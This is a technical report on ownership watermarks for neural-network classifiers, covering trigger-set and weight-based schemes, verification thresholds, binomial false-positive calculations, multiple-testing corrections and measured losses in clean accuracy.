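# Testing ownership watermarks in classifiers: clean accuracy, verification and false positives

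## What an ownership watermark is and what its evaluation measures

An ownership watermark is a secret behaviour or pattern that the maker of a machine-learning model builds into it so that they can later show that another model is a copy. This report covers watermarks in classifiers, which are programs (usually neural networks) that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. The technique comes from digital media, where rights holders hide identifying marks in images, audio and video.

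Training a good classifier takes data, computing time and expertise, but copying the finished file takes almost no effort. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, consider a company that sells trained models and fears that customers will resell or share them in breach of the licence. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, likewise argue that licensing a model requires robust proof of ownership. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in the IBM patent *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, instead describe a case in which an insider or malware leaks the model and a competitor uses it to set up a rival online service.

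A watermark prevents none of this, but it lets the owner recognise the stolen copy afterwards and pursue a claim. Boenisch (2020) points out in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* that this may be the only remedy left where theft is impossible to rule out. The mark is evidence that one model derives from another, which is a separate matter from legal title. Gu and colleagues note that "ownership" in their patent may mean no more than provenance.

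### Embedding, extraction and verification

*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey that also reports experiments, breaks a watermarking scheme into a few procedures. *Embed* takes a secret key, a message and a classifier (the host) and returns a marked model. *Extract* takes the key and a suspect model and returns a message. *Verify* compares the extracted message with the original, position by position, and computes the share of positions that match. *SoK* calls this share the success rate, while *TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) calls it watermark accuracy, which is clearer. Verification declares the watermark present if watermark accuracy reaches a fixed minimum, called the decision threshold.

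Verification accepts a partial match because a thief may have trained the copy further or compressed it, which can erase some of the message. A model with no connection to the owner will also match part of the message by chance, so the threshold has to fall between the match expected by chance and the match expected from an altered copy. Published thresholds vary widely. Pagnotta and colleagues require 90% of the message bits, although they think that much less could serve as reasonable proof. *DeepTracer* (2025), a scheme for tracing stolen models, has a threshold of 20%. Interpreting either threshold requires a calculation or an experiment to find how often an unmarked model reaches it.

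Adi and colleagues add a step before embedding, in which the owner publishes a commitment to the key, a cryptographic record that fixes the key without revealing it. Without it, anyone could query a stranger's model on arbitrary inputs, write down the answers and present them as a key. Verification therefore starts by checking that the key matches the commitment and then that the key's labels are wrong for their inputs. It then tests whether the suspect model gives those labels on all but a small fraction of the inputs.

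### Four kinds of scheme

Most schemes for classifiers put the watermark in the model's behaviour. The owner chooses a trigger set, a set of inputs paired with labels that an unmarked model should not give, and trains the classifier on these pairs together with its ordinary data. Security researchers call the result a backdoor. The method works because neural networks usually have more parameters than their task needs, so they can also memorise some arbitrary exceptions.

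Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract trigger images and gave each a random class; one swirl of colour, for example, was labelled "automobile". During training they added a couple of these images to every batch of ordinary ones, either from the start or after the network had learned its task. No rule connects the trigger images, so the network has to learn them one by one.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, instead built triggers that share a target label. In an example from the patent by Gu and colleagues, several of whom also wrote that paper, the owner stamps the word "TEST" on photographs of cars and trains and teaches the classifier to call them airplanes, while cars without the stamp are still labeled cars. Gaussian noise or images from an unrelated domain, such as a handwritten "1", can replace the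 stamp. With a shared label, the network can learn a general rule (stamp means airplane), and the matches are no longer independent evidence. An unmarked classifier that happens to label all noisy images "airplane" would match an entire noise key with that label, but only about a tenth of a key with labels drawn at random from ten classes.

A third kind starts from adversarial examples, inputs with a small, calculated alteration that pushes them towards or across the boundary between two classes. In *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) fill half of the key with altered images that the host gets wrong and half with altered images that it still gets right. They then train the host until it classifies all of them correctly. The labels in this key are the true ones, and the host matches half of them before it is marked. Chance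 agreement is therefore much higher than with random labels, so a watermark accuracy of, say, 60% is weaker evidence of a watermark here.

The remaining kind leaves behaviour alone and writes a message into the weights, the numbers that a network adjusts in training. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, average the filters of one layer into a single list of weights, w. The key is a secret matrix X with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry in row j and adds up the products: a sum of zero or more gives a 1, a negative sum gives a 0. To write the message, the owner trains the host on the cost

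E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w),

where E₀ is the ordinary training cost, E_R grows when the sums point to the wrong bits, and λ sets how much weight the message gets. Uchida and colleagues call E_R the "embedding loss". The same phrase is a convenient name for the accuracy that a host loses through marking, and that is its meaning from here on.

### Access to the suspect model, and what the mark carries

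Reading the weights requires white-box access, meaning access to the suspect model's parameters. A thief who runs the model as an online service is unlikely to provide this. Black-box verification needs only the model's answers to queries, which is the main advantage of trigger sets. Some schemes support both kinds of verification. *DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) reads its mark from the activity of the network's inner layers when the verifier has access to them, and otherwise from the final predictions.

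"Black-box" is a loose term, though. Lukas and colleagues use it for a service that returns a confidence value for every class. The method in Aramoon, Chen and Qu's *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* needs those values to estimate how the model's error changes when the input changes slightly, because it embeds the message in those changes. That method would fail if the service returned only the winning class, but a trigger set would still work.

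Schemes also differ in how much information the mark can carry. A zero-bit watermark is either present or absent, while a multi-bit watermark holds a string, which might encode the owner's signature or a serial number for each customer's copy. Weight-based schemes are naturally multi-bit. Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019), in *BlackMarks*, extract a string from black-box predictions by sorting the classes into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1, so that each answer to a trigger yields a bit. They report the bit error rate, which is one minus watermark accuracy, and require it to be zero. Papers do not always agree on which type a scheme is. Chen and colleagues count all black-box schemes before their own as zero-bit, whereas Lukas and colleagues list the scheme of Adi and colleagues as multi-bit, presumably because one can treat a series of random labels as a message.

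### A running example

One example is an image classifier with ten classes and a key of 50 secret triggers with random labels. The set-up comes from *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026). That paper mainly studies a family of lightweight classifiers that store each class as one very long vector, but it also watermarks conventional neural networks, and the example works the same way for both.

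The owner uses a secret seed to generate 50 artificial images of geometric shapes, called triggers, and to pick one of the ten classes at random as the label for each. Before releasing the model, the owner commits to the key, for instance by putting a timestamped hash (a short digital fingerprint) of it on a public ledger. The owner then trains the model on a mix of the triggers and the ordinary data. Poursiami and colleagues repeat each trigger until the copies total about 1% of the number of ordinary training images. They take 43,200 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so they use nine copies of each trigger, or 450 in all.

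To test a suspect model, the owner submits the 50 triggers, receives one class label for each and counts the matches. If 47 match, watermark accuracy is 94%. The owner tries to reject the null hypothesis that the suspect model was created independently of the key. Under that hypothesis, each random label has a one in ten chance of matching the model's answer, so the owner should expect about five matches.

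### Fidelity, validity and the false-positive rate

Fidelity is how little the watermark changes the host's performance on its ordinary task. It is usually measured by embedding loss, which is the unmarked model's test accuracy minus the marked model's, in percentage points. If the digit classifier scored 98.0% without the watermark and 97.6% with it, the embedding loss would be 0.4 points. The test images must be ordinary ones; accuracy on the triggers is measured separately.

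Validity is how reliably verification succeeds on models that carry the watermark. It is easy to confuse with watermark accuracy, which describes a single model. A marked model with 47 matches out of 50 has a watermark accuracy of 94%, but it counts as only one success in an estimate of validity. A good estimate needs many marked models, ideally with different keys.

*DeepTracer* defines the false-positive rate as the share of unmarked models on which watermark accuracy passes the threshold. When evaluators try many keys on each model, the natural unit to count is the model-key pair. "Unmarked" means without this owner's watermark, so the test should also include models that carry someone else's.

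These names are far from standard. Uchida and colleagues borrowed "fidelity" from image watermarking, where it refers to picture quality, while the standards body MPAI uses "imperceptibility" for the same property in networks. Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar called validity "reliability" in 2018 and "credibility" in 2019, and Aramoon and colleagues use both words for other things. "Effectiveness" often means validity too, but Le Merrer and colleagues use it for a requirement about false positives, that every other model must disagree with the marked one on at least one key input. Taken literally, this would also treat a slightly altered copy as a different model, so they relax it to a count of mismatches. In work on marking datasets, *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) puts high true-positive and low false-positive rates under a single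 heading, "verifiability".

| Name | Who uses it | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality-preserving | Adi and colleagues, Pagnotta and colleagues | Fidelity |
| Loyal, loyalty | Le Merrer and colleagues, Aramoon and colleagues | Fidelity |
| Imperceptibility | MPAI | Fidelity |
| Correctness | Adi and colleagues | Validity |
| Reliability | Rouhani and colleagues, Boenisch | Validity |
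| Reliability | Aramoon and colleagues | Low false-positive rate |
| Credibility | Chen and colleagues | Validity |
| Credibility | Aramoon and colleagues | Difficulty of forging a mark |
| Effective | Le Merrer and colleagues | Low false-positive rate |
| Integrity | Rouhani and colleagues, Boenisch, Lukas and colleagues | Low false-positive rate |
| Non-trivial ownership | Adi and colleagues | No false positives even for a claimant who designs the key |

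Non-trivial ownership is stricter than a low false-positive rate among honest owners. It requires that even someone who knows the algorithm and prepares a key in advance can't claim models they have never seen. "Uniqueness" has two senses. Rouhani and colleagues include in integrity the requirement that the key identify only the marked model, which again concerns false positives. Boenisch uses uniqueness to mean that each copy of a model carries its own mark, so the owner can tell which customer leaked it.

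### Why one figure is not enough

A scheme can trivially get a perfect score on any one of the three measurements alone. Boenisch describes a verification procedure that returns "yes" for every model. It detects every stolen copy, so its validity is perfect, but it also flags every honestly developed model as stolen. A procedure that always returns "no" has a false-positive rate of zero but detects no stolen copies. An empty watermark, where embedding returns the host model unchanged, has perfect fidelity because the embedding loss is exactly zero. But marked and unmarked models are then identical, so verification succeeds on both equally often, whatever the threshold.

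Real schemes face milder versions of the same trade-offs. Aramoon and colleagues use a parameter like the λ of Uchida and colleagues, and note that a large value can damage the host's accuracy, while a small one can fail to embed the message. The threshold affects both validity and the false-positive rate. In the running example, lowering it from 40 matches to 10 can raise both but cannot lower either. Embedding loss, validity and the false-positive rate therefore have to be measured with the same host, key length, embedding strength and threshold. An embedding loss measured at low embedding strength and a validity measured at high strength describe two different watermarks.

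## False-positive rates obtained by calculation

If an owner draws the labels of a key at random, elementary probability gives the exact false-positive rate without training an unmarked model. Many published schemes do not meet the strict conditions for this calculation.

### The binomial test

The owner draws a label for each of the K triggers uniformly from the C classes. If a suspect model was made independently of the key, its answer to each trigger therefore matches the label with probability 1/C. This probability is the same for an accurate classifier, a poor one and a program that answers "7" to every trigger. Because the owner draws each label separately, the matches are also independent of one another, even if the model's answers are all the same.

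The number of matches, M, therefore follows the binomial distribution for K trials with success probability 1/C, or Binomial(K, 1/C) for short. The probability of exactly j matches is

P(M = j) = (K choose j) × (1/C)^j × (1 − 1/C)^(K − j),

where (K choose j) is the number of ways to pick j triggers out of K. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities from the observed number of matches up to K, which is the chance that an independent model would do at least as well. The owner fixes a significance level in advance, say 1%, and declares a watermark if the p-value is below it. The smallest number of matches that passes, divided by K, is the decision threshold.

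In the running example, with 50 triggers and ten classes, an independent model matches at least 10 labels with probability 2.5% and at least 11 with probability 0.94%, so the decision threshold at the 1% level is 11 matches (22%). At the 0.1% level, the threshold is 14 matches (28%), because the probability of at least 13 is 0.1005%, slightly too high, and the probability of at least 14 is 0.029%. A suspect model with 47 matches has a p-value of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴³.

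The chance level depends on how matches are counted and how the key's labels are drawn. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) marks a dataset so that its owner can recognise models trained on it. It counts a match whenever the key's label is among the model's k highest-ranked classes, which raises the chance level from 1/C to k/C. With 1,000 classes and k = 10, the chance level is 1%. An owner whose triggers are real photographs may also want to exclude each photograph's true class when drawing its label. In a ten-class problem, the chance of a match is then at most 1/9. A false-positive rate of 1% now requires 12 matches out of 50, but 14 are still enough for 0.1%.

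### Randomness in the key, not in the model

A false-positive rate of 0.029% means that, for any one unmarked model, 0.029% of the keys the owner might have drawn would wrongly flag it. It does not mean that the key the owner drew flags 0.029% of unmarked models. Suppose every unmarked digit classifier answers "8" to geometric shapes. A key in which "8" appears 14 times would flag all of them, while a key with 13 or fewer would flag none.

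The average false-positive rate over keys limits how likely a particular key is to have a much higher rate. If the average is 0.029%, then at most 2.9% of keys can flag 1% or more of unmarked models, since otherwise the average would be higher. An owner has to test a specific key on real unmarked models to find its rate.

Some recent papers on related problems specify whether their guarantees average over keys or hold for a fixed key. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), which concerns text, uses the null hypothesis that the suspect model's output is independent of the secret key, and states that its guarantees are over the randomness of the key. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) has one result that averages over keys and another for a fixed, deployed key. In the fixed-key result, the probability of a detection error falls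 exponentially as the verifier pools more images, provided that the average score is below the threshold for unmarked images and above it for marked images. If a particular key puts the average score of unmarked images above the threshold, pooling more of them makes a false positive more likely.

Other calculations treat the model's weights as random. Kuribayashi, Yasui and Malik (2023), in *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model*, hide a codeword by making some secretly chosen weights large and others small. They assume that the weights of an unmarked network follow a uniform or a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, calculate what the same positions would look like in such a network, and derive a detection threshold from the difference. The threshold's reliability depends on how well this assumption fits other people's networks. The binomial test needs no such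 assumption, because the owner controls the key.

Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *ChainMarks* how much the choice can matter. They hold the labels fixed and treat the trigger inputs as random. To measure how often an unmarked network gives each answer, they fed 10 million random inputs to a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network assigned 99.6% of the inputs to one class and none to five others. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, 94% went to one class and none to 49 others. They kept sampling until one of those 49 came up, which took another 11.5 million inputs on average and implied a combined probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁸ for the 49 classes.

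From the CIFAR-10 figures, Choi and colleagues calculate that 14 matches out of 100 triggers are enough at a level of 10⁻⁷, but the binomial test requires 29. The results differ because their approximation sets the expected number of matches at ten, which is correct only if the dominant class appears about ten times among the 100 labels. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, so the count varies. If the digits of the signature behave like random draws, about 12% of signatures contain the dominant class 14 times or more. With those signatures, an unmarked network that puts nearly everything in that class would usually pass the 14-match threshold. Their general formula avoids the problem by using the actual labels. They expect real copies to match far more than 14 triggers, so an owner could adopt the stricter threshold with little risk of missing a copy.

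### A check with 36,000 trials per dataset

Poursiami and colleagues tested the binomial calculation in October 2026. Their main host models were three lightweight hyperdimensional classifiers, with small neural networks as references. They used four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), ISOLET (recordings of spoken letters) and UCI-HAR (smartphone motion data labelled by activity). For each dataset they ran 36,000 negative trials, and in each trial they queried a model with an unrelated 50-trigger key. Some of the models were unmarked, and others carried a watermark from a different key.

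| Dataset | Classes | Level | Matches needed (of 50) | Calculated rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1% | 11 | 0.935% | 0.925% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.1% | 14 | 0.029% | 0.014% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 1% | 11 | 0.935% | 0.966% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.1% | 14 | 0.029% | 0.042% |
| ISOLET | 26 | 1% | 7 | 0.291% | 0.281% |
| ISOLET | 26 | 0.1% | 8 | 0.061% | 0.067% |
| UCI-HAR | 6 | 1% | 16 | 0.573% | 0.547% |
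| UCI-HAR | 6 | 0.1% | 18 | 0.077% | 0.056% |

The observed rates are close to the calculated ones. The largest relative gaps are at the 0.1% level, where the counts are small. There were about five false positives on MNIST and about 15 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with a calculated ten for each. Chance easily produces differences of that size. In several rows, the calculated rates are well below the nominal levels because the threshold must be a whole number of matches. On ISOLET, a threshold of six matches would give a rate above 1%, so the threshold has to be seven, which gives a rate of less than a third of 1%.

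If the labels are uniform and independent of the models, the calculated rate must be right, so the trials mainly test the implementation. A faulty random-number generator or an accidental link between keys and models would have produced a gap between the calculated and observed rates. Poursiami and colleagues repeated their experiments with only three random seeds, so the 36,000 trials must consist largely of new keys tried on the same few models. This is a sensible way to check a probability over keys, but it gives much less information about how often one fixed key would produce false positives across thousands of independently built classifiers. They also report a single rate per dataset, without a breakdown by host.

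### Triggers that share a target class

The calculation fails badly when all triggers have the same label. Suppose the owner picks one of the ten classes at random as the label for all 50 triggers, and an unmarked model puts all 50 in a single class. The two classes are the same with probability 1/10, in which case every trigger matches, and otherwise none does. The false-positive rate is therefore 10% at any threshold above zero, regardless of the number of triggers. The expected number of matches is five, as with random labels, but the standard deviation is 15 instead of 2.1.

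The problem can also arise with less extreme unmarked models. With a shared target, watermark accuracy is the share of triggers that the model puts in the target class. If the threshold is T, at most 1/T classes can each receive that share, so when the target is drawn at random from C classes, the false-positive rate can be as high as roughly 1/(T × C). For ten classes and a threshold of 20%, the worst case is 50%, which occurs when the model spreads the triggers evenly over five classes. Raising the threshold to 90% reduces the worst case to 10%. With 1,000 classes and a 90% threshold, it is 0.1%, so shared targets are a much smaller problem for hosts with many classes.

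The ResNet-18 tested by Choi and colleagues put 99.6% of random inputs in one class, which is very close to the worst case for a high threshold. Those inputs were pure noise, and stamped photographs would probably spread over more classes. But there is no reason to expect a network to spread unfamiliar images evenly across classes, and schemes with a shared target class are still common. In *ComMark* (2025), for example, all verification samples have the same target class, and the owner compares the success rate with a predefined threshold.

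*DeepTracer* applies the binomial formula to such a key. Its triggers are collages of pictures from four classes, all with one target label. The paper argues that an unmarked model is very unlikely to have learned this combination of classes and label, so its answers must be nearly random, with a 1/10 chance of giving the target label for each collage. For 2,000 triggers and a threshold of 20%, the formula then gives a false-positive rate of around 10⁻⁴⁰. But the answers need not be random. A model that has never seen the collages may still answer them systematically, for example with the class of whichever picture is most prominent, and its 2,000 answers will then tend to be the same.

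*DeepTracer* may still have a low false-positive rate. Its target is the class to which an unmarked reference model gives the lowest probability for the collages, and it discards any collage that this model assigns to the target. Both steps should reduce false positives, at least for models that resemble the reference. But the protection depends on that resemblance, which only tests on other unmarked models can establish. The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ is not evidence of it. Bouaziz and colleagues make a similar objection to the p-values in earlier work on marking datasets with backdoors, because nobody had proved that an honest model satisfies the null hypothesis. Their solution is to use many keys, each with its own random label.

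### Triggers that depend on a model

Random labels lose their value as evidence if the owner chooses among them after seeing the suspect model's answers. Someone who draws 500 triggers with random labels, tries them on a stranger's ten-class model and keeps only the matches will have about 50 left. The formula would give these a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁰. A commitment to the triggers and labels made before the suspect model appeared rules this out.

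Selecting keys on the owner's own model is less serious but can still distort the calculation. Bouaziz and colleagues generate 20 keys and keep the ten for which their marking procedure worked best. The labels of the original 20 were uniform, but those of the ten kept may not be. If some patterns were easier to attach to a label because networks already tend to predict that label for them, an unmarked network could do the same. The effect may well be small, and an owner can avoid it by drawing the key once and using all of it.

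The adversarial key of Le Merrer and colleagues breaks the assumption in another way, because its labels are the true ones. If an unmarked ten-class model got 30 out of 50 right, the binomial formula with a chance level of 1/10 would put the probability of this at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, although the result is not unusual. A higher chance level, such as one half, would help only partly, because whether a model resists one alteration is related to whether it resists the next. A dishonest claimant can also design triggers that transfer to other people's models.

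### Messages made of bits

When the watermark is a string of bits, an unmarked model has an expected watermark accuracy of 50%. A threshold given as a percentage is hard to interpret without the length of the message. Pagnotta and colleagues say that an accuracy above 58% could count as reasonable proof. An unmarked model exceeds 58% about 19% of the time with 32 bits, about 0.5% of the time with 256 bits, and less than one time in a million with 1,000 bits.

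The calculation also depends on what is assumed to be random. If the owner draws the message uniformly and independently of the model, each bit matches with probability one half, whatever bits the model yields. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026), which concerns models that generate video, instead assumes that the bits extracted from an unmarked model are uniform and independent. It acknowledges that earlier work found slight biases towards 0 or 1 at certain positions. Such biases are harmless if the message is random, but they can matter if it has a pattern, such as a company name in standard ASCII text, which has a zero at every eighth position.

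Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, get around this by computing the message from the key. They write 256 bits into a network's weights, and the bits are an irreversible hash of the secret matrix that serves as the key. Assuming that the hash behaves like a uniform random string, they bound the probability that an unrelated key reaches a watermark accuracy of ρ on n bits by

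(1/2ⁿ) × Σ (n choose i), summed from i = 0 to i = n − ⌈ρn⌉,

where i counts the wrong bits and ⌈ρn⌉ is ρn rounded up. They set the threshold at 88.28%, or 226 bits, and give a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸. Evaluating the sum gives about 2⁻¹²⁶, and 227 bits would be needed to get below 2⁻¹²⁸, but nobody will ever notice the difference. When they tried ten random forged messages on marked ResNet-18 networks, the average accuracy was 48.6% with CIFAR-10 and 49.4% with CIFAR-100, close to the expected 50%. The bound applies to a single attempt. A claimant who tries many keys and presents the best one has a better chance, although 2⁻¹²⁶ leaves a great deal of room.

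The bound in *RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) rests on more assumptions. The host networks, CLIP and DINOv2, are visual foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that turn an image into a list of numbers and that others adapt to classification or further tasks. The owner takes 1,000 images and assigns each a random 32-bit message. A small encoder network combines each image with its message before they enter the host, and a small decoder network reads a message from the host's output. An image counts as detected if at most five of the 32 bits are wrong.

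If every bit from an unmarked model matched with probability one half, a single image would pass by chance about 0.006% of the time. If that probability were 60%, the rate would be 0.28%, about fifty times as high. One half is hard to justify here because the encoder has already mixed the message into the input, so an unrelated model that preserves enough detail of the image could pass some of the message on to the decoder. Chistyakova and Pautov therefore estimate the match rate from 1,000 independent models, adjusting the confidence limits for the number of images. They calculate a probability of 10⁻⁴ that an independent model has more than 600 of its 1,000 images detected, and of 10⁻⁶ that a real copy has fewer than 750.

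These figures assume that all bit positions have the same match rate, that the images are independent, and that future suspect models resemble the sampled ones. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, since the same model and decoder process all 1,000 images. The derivation also uses the match rate for a single bit where it should use the probability that a whole image passes. For false positives this errs on the safe side, because an unrelated model is more likely to match one given bit than at least 27 out of 32. *ActiveMark* (2025), a scheme for the same type of host, sets its threshold with the same single-image formula and also assumes equal match rates across positions.

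### Choosing a level and correcting for repeated tests

A level of 1% may be acceptable when an owner has independent grounds to suspect one particular model, but it is much too lax for a search. Suppose an owner scans 1,000 unrelated models and one genuine copy, and requires 11 matches out of 50. The scan will flag about nine unrelated models alongside the copy, so a flagged model is probably unrelated even though its p-value is below 1%.

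Scanning at 0.1% is better but still not good enough. If each of 1,000 independent tests has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the running example, rounding to whole matches gives a threshold of 14 matches and lowers the rate per test to 0.029%. This reduces the chance of at least one false accusation to about 25%, still far above the 0.1% that the owner may have had in mind.

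The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 0.1% across 1,000 models, the owner tests each model at a significance level of one in a million. For 50 triggers and ten classes, the calculation is as follows.

| Models scanned | Level for each model | Matches needed (of 50) | Upper limit on the chance of any false accusation |
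|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 14 | 0.029% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 15 | 0.074% |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 17 | 0.038% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 18 | 0.076% |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 22 | 0.054% |

The correction doesn't affect detection of an intact copy, whose 47 matches easily meet the threshold in every row. It does make it harder to detect copies that have lost most of the watermark. Suppose a thief's further training leaves only 30% of the trigger labels in place. A key of 40 triggers then yields 12 matches on average, enough for a single test at 0.1%. At one in a million, 70 triggers are too few, and the owner needs 80, which yield 24 matches on average. Even then, the copy would pass only about half the time because its expected number of matches is right at the threshold, so reliable detection requires a still longer key.

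The number of classes matters at least as much. To keep the false-positive rate below one in a million, an owner with 50 triggers needs 18 matches if the classifier has ten classes, but only seven if it has 100. With two classes, as in a spam filter, the owner needs 42 matches, which leaves little room for damage to the watermark.

Owners need to count keys as well as models when they correct for multiple tests. If a company gives each customer a copy with its own key and tries every key on every suspect model, 100 customers and 1,000 suspect models lead to 100,000 tests. The correction has to cover all of them, including those that found no watermark. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) derives the same effect of adding keys for language models, where the bound on false positives rises with the number of keys.

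The Bonferroni correction works even if the tests are related, as they usually are when the owner uses the same key to test every model. If all 1,000 models answered the triggers identically, the owner would accuse either none of them or all of them. Methods that multiply evidence across models can fail when the tests are related. Bouaziz and colleagues train four models on their marked data, test each with the same keys and combine the p-values by Fisher's method, which is valid for independent tests. Their best combined p-value with the top ten classes is about 10⁻⁷⁴, from four models that each match all ten keys. But four unmarked models could give similar answers and so match the same keys by chance, which means the combined figure overstates the evidence. A single model that matches all ten keys already has a p-value of 10⁻²⁰, which is more than enough evidence.

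An owner can also lower the match threshold by testing in two stages. The owner first scans all the models with 50 triggers, flags those with at least 11 matches, and tests only the flagged models on another 50 triggers with freshly drawn labels. For 1,000 unrelated models, requiring 15 matches at the second stage keeps the chance of any false accusation below 0.1%, whereas a single stage requires 18. The host has to learn 100 triggers instead of 50, and the second set must stay secret during the scan. Choi and colleagues' key allows this because each trigger is the hash of another, and the owner reveals them in an order that does not give away the ones still in reserve.

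## Experiments on whether the watermark changes clean accuracy

Longer keys make false positives rarer, but the host model has to learn them, which may reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. No formula gives the size of this reduction, so evaluators have to train models with and without the watermark and compare their accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs not used to train either model.

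Lukas and colleagues report the result as an embedding loss, which is negative if the marked model did better. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025), a scheme that gives each customer's copy its own mark, lists the change in "clean data performance". *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a "preserving rate", apparently the marked model's accuracy as a percentage of the unmarked model's. Percentage points are easier to interpret if the reader also knows the starting accuracy. For example, a drop from 98.0% to 97.6% is 0.4 points, but it means the model makes a fifth more mistakes.

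### Choosing the unmarked model

In a fair comparison, the watermarked and unwatermarked models differ only in the watermark. Both need the same architecture, ordinary training data, number of training steps and rule for picking the final version. They also need the same augmentation (random crops, flips and other changes that make the training images more varied). Each side should include several models trained from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training images.

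The unmarked model's training data determines what the comparison measures. *ComMark* turns 10% of the training images into triggers by compressing and relabelling them. Comparison with an unmarked model trained on all the original images measures the total accuracy the owner loses, while comparison with one trained on only the other 90% measures the effect of the triggers alone. *ComMark* also adds cropped, blurred, rotated and recompressed copies of half the images in every pass through the data. This is a form of augmentation, so the unmarked model needs it too if the comparison is to isolate the watermark.

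The right baseline also depends on when the owner adds the watermark. If the host learns the triggers from the start, the baseline is a network trained from scratch in the same way without them. If the owner fine-tunes a finished host, two baselines are useful. Comparing the marked network with the finished host shows how much accuracy the owner loses by marking it. Comparing the marked network with a copy of the host that had the same extra training on ordinary data shows whether the triggers or the extra training caused the change.

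In Lukas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, embedding a trigger set that does not depend on the host took about 20% as long as training the host. If the host was still improving when its original training stopped, that much extra training could raise its accuracy enough to hide a loss caused by the watermark. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, even the slowest scheme added less than 2% to the training time.

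### Published embedding losses

In 2021, Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarking schemes on a Wide ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For most schemes, embedding the watermark lowered clean accuracy by about one point on both datasets. DeepSigns lowered it by more than three points on ImageNet. DeepMarks, which writes a message into the weights much as Uchida and colleagues' scheme does, lowered it the least on both.

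One of the eleven, DAWN, changes a small share of an online service's answers instead of changing the model, so that any copy trained on those answers also learns the wrong ones. Its embedding loss is roughly the share of correct answers that it makes wrong, and the owner can set that share directly.

The earlier *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2018) had more varied results. It marked host models with 20 triggers or, for the white-box schemes, a message of only four bits. Subtracting the marked models' accuracies from those of the unmarked models gives the following embedding losses in percentage points.

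| Scheme | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Merrer and colleagues | 0.30 | 3.57 | 14.42 | 0.00 |
| Adi and colleagues | 1.06 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Zhang and colleagues (mean of three key types) | 0.03 | 0.94 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| DeepSigns, black-box | −0.07 | −3.01 | −0.61 | 0.90 |
| DeepSigns, white-box | 0.41 | −2.23 | −0.60 | – |
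| Uchida and colleagues | 0.20 | −1.59 | −0.21 | – |

That host lost 14 points because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the 20 adversarial triggers alone, whereas the other black-box schemes mixed their triggers with ordinary training images. Fine-tuning a network on only 20 unusual images can undo much of its earlier training. The loss is therefore better evidence about fine-tuning without ordinary data than about adversarial triggers.

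The small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy before marking is listed as 80.60% for the schemes of Le Merrer and Adi, but 78.47% for the other four. With 80.60% as the baseline for all six, the gain for black-box DeepSigns shrinks from 3.01 points to 0.88, the scheme of Uchida and colleagues goes from a gain of 1.59 points to a loss of 0.54, and the loss for the scheme of Zhang and colleagues grows from 0.94 points to 3.07. Chen and colleagues, three of whom also created DeepSigns, conclude that it has the best overall performance.

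More recent papers still find losses. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained marked models on about 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images with 200 triggers, and trained unmarked models with the same settings. The unmarked ResNet-18 reached 87.86% clean accuracy. Versions marked with the method of Adi and colleagues scored between 87.45% and 88.06%, depending on the type of trigger and the labels. Versions marked with ROWBACK, which trains a changing selection of layers, scored 2.0 to 2.7 points lower than the unmarked model.

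Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE) had the largest loss, between 5.6 and 5.8 points. It trains the classifier to represent triggers internally much like ordinary images, so that a thief who copies the classifier's ordinary behavior also copies the watermark. Clean accuracy hardly varied across four very different types of trigger (82.08% to 82.31%), so the training method probably caused the loss.

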